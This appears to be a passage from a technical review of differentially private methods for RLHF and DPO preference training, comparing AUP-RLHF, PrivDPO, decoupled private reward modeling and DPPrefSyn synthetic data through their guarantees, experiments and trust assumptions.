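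## Adding the noise during training instead of at the rater

If raters trust the company with their true labels, the company can combine the labels and then add noise to the result. In the earlier win-rate example, one noisy bit from each of 1,800 raters gave a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the company instead averaged the true labels and added Laplace noise, a common choice for a single number, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points to give the same rater-level ε of ln 3.

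Collecting true labels also makes quality control easier. The company can spot a rater who is guessing with about 11 known-answer questions, instead of about 210 after two rounds of randomized response at 0.75. If the privacy guarantee covers everything a rater submits, it still holds when raters change their minds, so no device has to store old answers.

Training a reward model is harder to protect than a single average, because the labels affect the model at every training step.

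### AUP-RLHF: one average gradient per rater

Zhang and colleagues designed AUP-RLHF to protect all of a rater's labels together. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each label, which shows how to change the model's weights to fit that label better. AUP-RLHF averages each rater's gradients into one.

1. The software picks a random batch of raters and averages the gradients from each rater's labels.
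2. It counts how many pairs of raters have average gradients within a distance τ of each other and adds noise to the count. If fewer than about 80% of pairs agree, training stops.
3. For each rater, it counts how many raters in the batch are within 2τ. It drops the rater if the count is below half the batch and keeps the rater if it is at least two-thirds. In between, the chance of staying rises steadily from 0 to 1.
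4. It averages the remaining gradients, adds Gaussian noise proportional to τ divided by the batch size, and updates the model.

The usual alternative, user-wise DP-SGD, clips each rater's average gradient to a fixed maximum length C and adds noise proportional to C. If all raters share one reward function, the distance between their average gradients shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels per rater, so τ can be much smaller than C.

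For a linear reward model with d weights and n raters, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error in the weights is at most of the order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{d\sqrt d}{\sqrt m\,n\,\varepsilon},$$

ignoring logarithms. Both terms shrink as m grows, whereas the error bound for flipping each label at ε/m increases. The second term, which is the cost of privacy, is still d times as large as in their lower bound.

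The proof is a poor guide to practical settings. It assumes on the order of (nm)² training steps, or about 8 billion for 90,000 labels, while the experiments used at most about 900. For the same dataset, the proof's formula for τ gives a value roughly eight times the largest possible distance between two raters' gradients. Privacy holds for any τ, but AUP-RLHF reduces the noise only if τ is small.

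The assumption that raters share one reward function matters too, because steps 2 and 3 favour the majority. Suppose a batch contains only political items, and the raters fall into two camps whose gradients are far apart. If the minority is 10% of the batch, 82% of pairs agree and training continues. But each minority rater's gradient is close to only 10% of the gradients in the batch, so step 3 drops them all and the reward model learns only the majority's view. If the minority is larger than about 11%, too few pairs agree and training stops.

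### Useful training only at ε = 8

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on two tasks. The first was writing positive film reviews, using IMDb data with 10 labels from each of 2,500 raters. The second was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with 50 labels from each of 1,800 raters. They trained only the last layer of a small pretrained reward model, then used PPO to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B against it. They set ε to 3 or 8 and allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁵.

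They compared AUP-RLHF with user-wise DP-SGD, randomized response at ε/m per label, and group privacy, which protects each label strongly enough to keep the total privacy loss from a rater's m labels within ε. On the film reviews, AUP-RLHF had the highest reward for a given distance from the starting model.

For the summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model with the same model before preference training. At ε = 3, every method's win rate was below 50%, so preference training made the summaries worse. AUP-RLHF's win rate on Gemma-2-2B was 39% at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. However, ε = 8 lets an observer's odds change by a factor of about 3,000, enough to move a 50:50 belief to 99.97%. A real attacker would probably learn less, but the formal guarantee is weak.

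The raters in these experiments all have the same number of labels and seem to be artificial groups. If the groups are artificial, their average gradients would be more similar than those of real people with different tastes, which would make the task easier for AUP-RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the noise that two of the methods added on TL;DR.

| Labels per rater | AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 1 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 3 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 3 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 8 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
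|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2.43 | 2.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

At ε = 1 and 50 labels per rater, AUP-RLHF adds slightly more noise, although they conclude that it always adds less. The noise rises down each column because the total number of labels is fixed, so more labels per rater means fewer raters. In theory, going from 5 to 50 labels per rater should multiply AUP-RLHF's noise by √10, or 3.2, and at ε = 3 the measured factor is 3.3. A company with a trusted trainer therefore still benefits from spreading the work across many raters, though less than it would if devices flipped each label.

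### PrivDPO: noise in one direction

AUP-RLHF adds noise to every weight it trains. PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, adds far less noise by using a property of DPO.

For an item with responses A and B, let v be the direction in which to change the model's weights to make A more likely and B less likely. This direction depends on the text and the current model, but not on the label. Let ψ be the probability that the model currently gives to B being the preferred response. If the rater prefers A, DPO moves the weights along v by an amount proportional to ψ. If the rater prefers B, the amount is proportional to ψ − 1, which is negative, so the weights move the other way. Swapping the label therefore changes only the multiplier of v, always by exactly 1.

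PrivDPO randomizes this multiplier. If ε = ln 3, ψ = 0.3 and the rater prefers A, the multiplier becomes 0.8 with probability 0.75 and −1.2 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.3. The software does this by rescaling the loss on each item, so it doesn't need to extract any single item's gradient. Extracting one would take more than 100 gigabytes of memory for a 32-billion-parameter model.

This is why one pass of PrivDPO matches training on flipped labels with the debiased loss. In this example, that loss replaces the reported label with 1.5 or −0.5. Subtracting the model's current probability for A, 0.7, gives 0.8 or −1.2, with the same probabilities as before. *Provably Robust DPO* had already presented this loss for DPO in 2024, and the loss's gradients match PrivDPO's at every ε.

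Jiang and colleagues' criticism that randomized response is biased therefore applies only to their own baseline, which used the ordinary DPO loss. Raters gain nothing by giving PrivDPO their true labels, because a company could train the same model without receiving those labels.

Flipping labels on the device is better if training makes several passes through the data. PrivDPO draws new noise on each pass, and the privacy losses add up. If the total ε is 1, each of two passes gets 0.5, and 1,000 labels then carry about as much information as 113 unflipped ones. If the labels are instead flipped once at ε = 1, both passes can use them, and they carry about as much information as 214 unflipped ones.

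PrivDPO's guarantee is per label, meaning it applies to datasets that differ in one preference annotation. A rater who gives 50 labels at ε = 0.5 could therefore have a total privacy loss of 25. Jiang and colleagues leave rater-level protection to future work.

### Results from 3 to 32 billion parameters

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO by training four sizes of Qwen2.5 on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5. The table shows each model's ranking accuracy and reward margin.

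| Parameters | Accuracy, flips with ordinary loss | Accuracy, PrivDPO | Margin, flips with ordinary loss | Margin, PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% | 0.085 | 0.383 |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% | 0.081 | 0.388 |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% | 0.056 | 0.358 |

PrivDPO improves with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then levels off, while the uncorrected baseline hardly improves. These results are the best available evidence that the debiased loss works on large models. PrivDPO models of about 3 billion parameters, trained at ε = 0.5, won 40% to 50% of comparisons against models trained by ordinary DPO on true labels, across three datasets.

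Jiang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose methods for randomizing the multiplier, Duchi's mechanism and the piecewise mechanism. Both are designed to be unbiased, but they add more noise because they allow for any value in a range, while the multiplier has only two possible values. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at ε = 0.5, they reached 56.9% and 56.1% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for flips without a correction, so the extra noise harmed the ranking more than bias did.

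### Protecting the prompt as well

When prompts come from users' own conversations, the noise has to hide the whole record (the prompt, both responses and the label). Jiang and colleagues tried this with DP-SGD, which limits the length of each record's gradient and adds noise to every weight. Even at ε = 16, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 55% accuracy, compared with 64% without noise, and training took six times as long.

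*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, March 2026) reduces the damage by training far fewer weights privately. The method freezes a pretrained language model and uses DP-SGD to train only a linear reward model on top of it. By the post-processing rule, anything the company then does with that reward model causes no further privacy loss. In the experiments, the original language model generates several candidate responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best.

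This also avoids the distortion caused by clipping very large gradients. When DP-SGD trains a whole language model, a single record can have an extremely large gradient. In a linear reward model, the features limit the gradient's size, so the company can set the clipping threshold at that limit and rarely has to clip anything.

Cho and Sun prove that the resulting model's shortfall in penalized reward is at most of the order

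$$\eta\left(\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where n is the number of records and a larger η lets the model move further from its starting point. The second term comes from privacy. At n = 32,000 and ε = 0.5 it is 8,000 times smaller than the first, though the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

Their main experiment used Gemma-2B-IT, with 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF for training and another 8,000 for testing. The reward model ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. The small change suggests that the frozen features limit accuracy more than the noise does. Applying randomized response to 32,000 labels at ε = 0.5 would leave the equivalent of about 1,900 noiseless labels.

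Two baselines that trained the language model itself with noise scored only 52% to 53%. Part of that gap may come from how Cho and Sun ranked responses. They used the total probability that each baseline gave a response, which tends to favour short responses, and, unlike Jiang and colleagues, they did not subtract the original model's score.

Picking from several candidates also works only if one of them is good. In one example, a user asked for a company founder's phone number. With two or four candidates, the reward model picked a response with an invented number, and with eight or more it picked a refusal.

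### Replacing the private data with synthetic data

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, published in May 2026, introduces DPPrefSyn, a five-step method for turning private comparisons into an artificial dataset.

1. DPPrefSyn converts each response, together with its prompt, into a list of about 1,000 numbers, and subtracts the rejected response's list from the preferred one's.
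2. It compresses these differences to 20 numbers and sorts them into five clusters, adding noise in both operations. Each cluster is meant to capture a different kind of taste.
3. It trains a linear reward model for each cluster with DP-SGD.
4. For each of a set of public prompts, a language model writes five responses, and DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random in proportion to its size.
5. That cluster's reward model scores the responses. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest becomes the rejected one, unless their scores are too close.

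The company can train any number of models on the resulting pairs without further privacy loss. Using several clusters also helps keep minority tastes in the data, whereas AUP-RLHF might discard them as outliers. But ε bounds the privacy loss from one record, not from everything a rater contributes.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on the synthetic pairs, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the preferred responses in the test data.

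| Dataset | DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 | Private training on real data, ε = 2 | Training on real data without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 11.0% | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 56.5% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| TL;DR | 68.5% | 62.0% | 64.5% |

DPPrefSyn beats even training on the real data without noise, so much of its advantage must come from something other than how it handles privacy. The likely source is Llama-7B-chat, the language model that writes the responses. On HH-RLHF, imitating the preferred synthetic responses gave 55.2%, and training on the preferences added only 1.3 points, compared with 6 points on TL;DR.

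The choice of generator can matter far more than ε. When the researchers trained Qwen-3-4B on OpenAssistant at ε = 4, synthetic data from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct gave a win rate of 86.5%, while data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 51.7%. Private training on real data gave 54.9%. They report that DPPrefSyn still outperforms the other methods when all of them share the same prompts or the same generator.

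They also ran the attack that Feng and colleagues designed to detect whether a record was in the training data. At ε = 4, the attack scored about 0.51 against models trained on synthetic pairs and 0.62 to 0.70 against models trained privately on real records, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The low score is unsurprising, because the models trained on synthetic pairs were never trained on the real records.

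### Whom the rater has to trust

The methods in this section all start from true labels, so their guarantees don't cover a breach of the company's database. The table compares them with two-round randomized response at 0.75 per round.

| Method | Who receives the true labels | What a breach of the stored data exposes | What ε covers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds on the rater's device | Nobody else | Noisy labels, which take a 50:50 belief to at most 75% | One label | At least 16 times as many labels as without noise |
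| PrivDPO | The company | Every true label | One label | About 17 times as many at ε = 0.5, 4.7 times at ε = 1 |
| AUP-RLHF | The company | Every true label, grouped by rater | All of one rater's labels | 90,000 labels from 1,800 raters were too few at ε = 3 but enough at ε = 8 |
| Cho and Sun | The company | Every prompt, response and true label | One record | With 32,000 records, accuracy was almost the same at ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 |
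| DPPrefSyn | The company | Every prompt, response and true label | One record | About 14,000 real records and 5,000 public prompts beat training on the real data alone |

AUP-RLHF gives raters the broadest protection against people who see the model, but it makes a data breach more damaging because the company has to keep the links between each person's labels for training. The methods that protect single labels or records don't need those links.

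Raters also have to trust the company to count every use of their labels, because each new training run on the true labels adds privacy loss. Ten runs of AUP-RLHF at ε = 3, perhaps to find a good τ, could add up to a total ε of 30 for someone who sees all ten models. A company can reuse labels flipped on the device in any number of runs without further privacy loss. It can also reuse synthetic pairs or a private reward model this way, and could delete the true labels after making either one.

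Noisy labels are safer in a breach, but an intruder could still infer a rater's beliefs from many related items, as in the immigration example.

A company could combine the two approaches by having devices flip each label at ε = 2 and then running AUP-RLHF with the debiased loss. An intruder who initially thought both labels equally likely could then be at most 88% sure of any one label, and people who saw only the model would face the rater-level limit. The flips would push raters' average gradients about 1.3 times further apart on evenly divided items, so τ and the training noise would have to increase by about the same factor. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.
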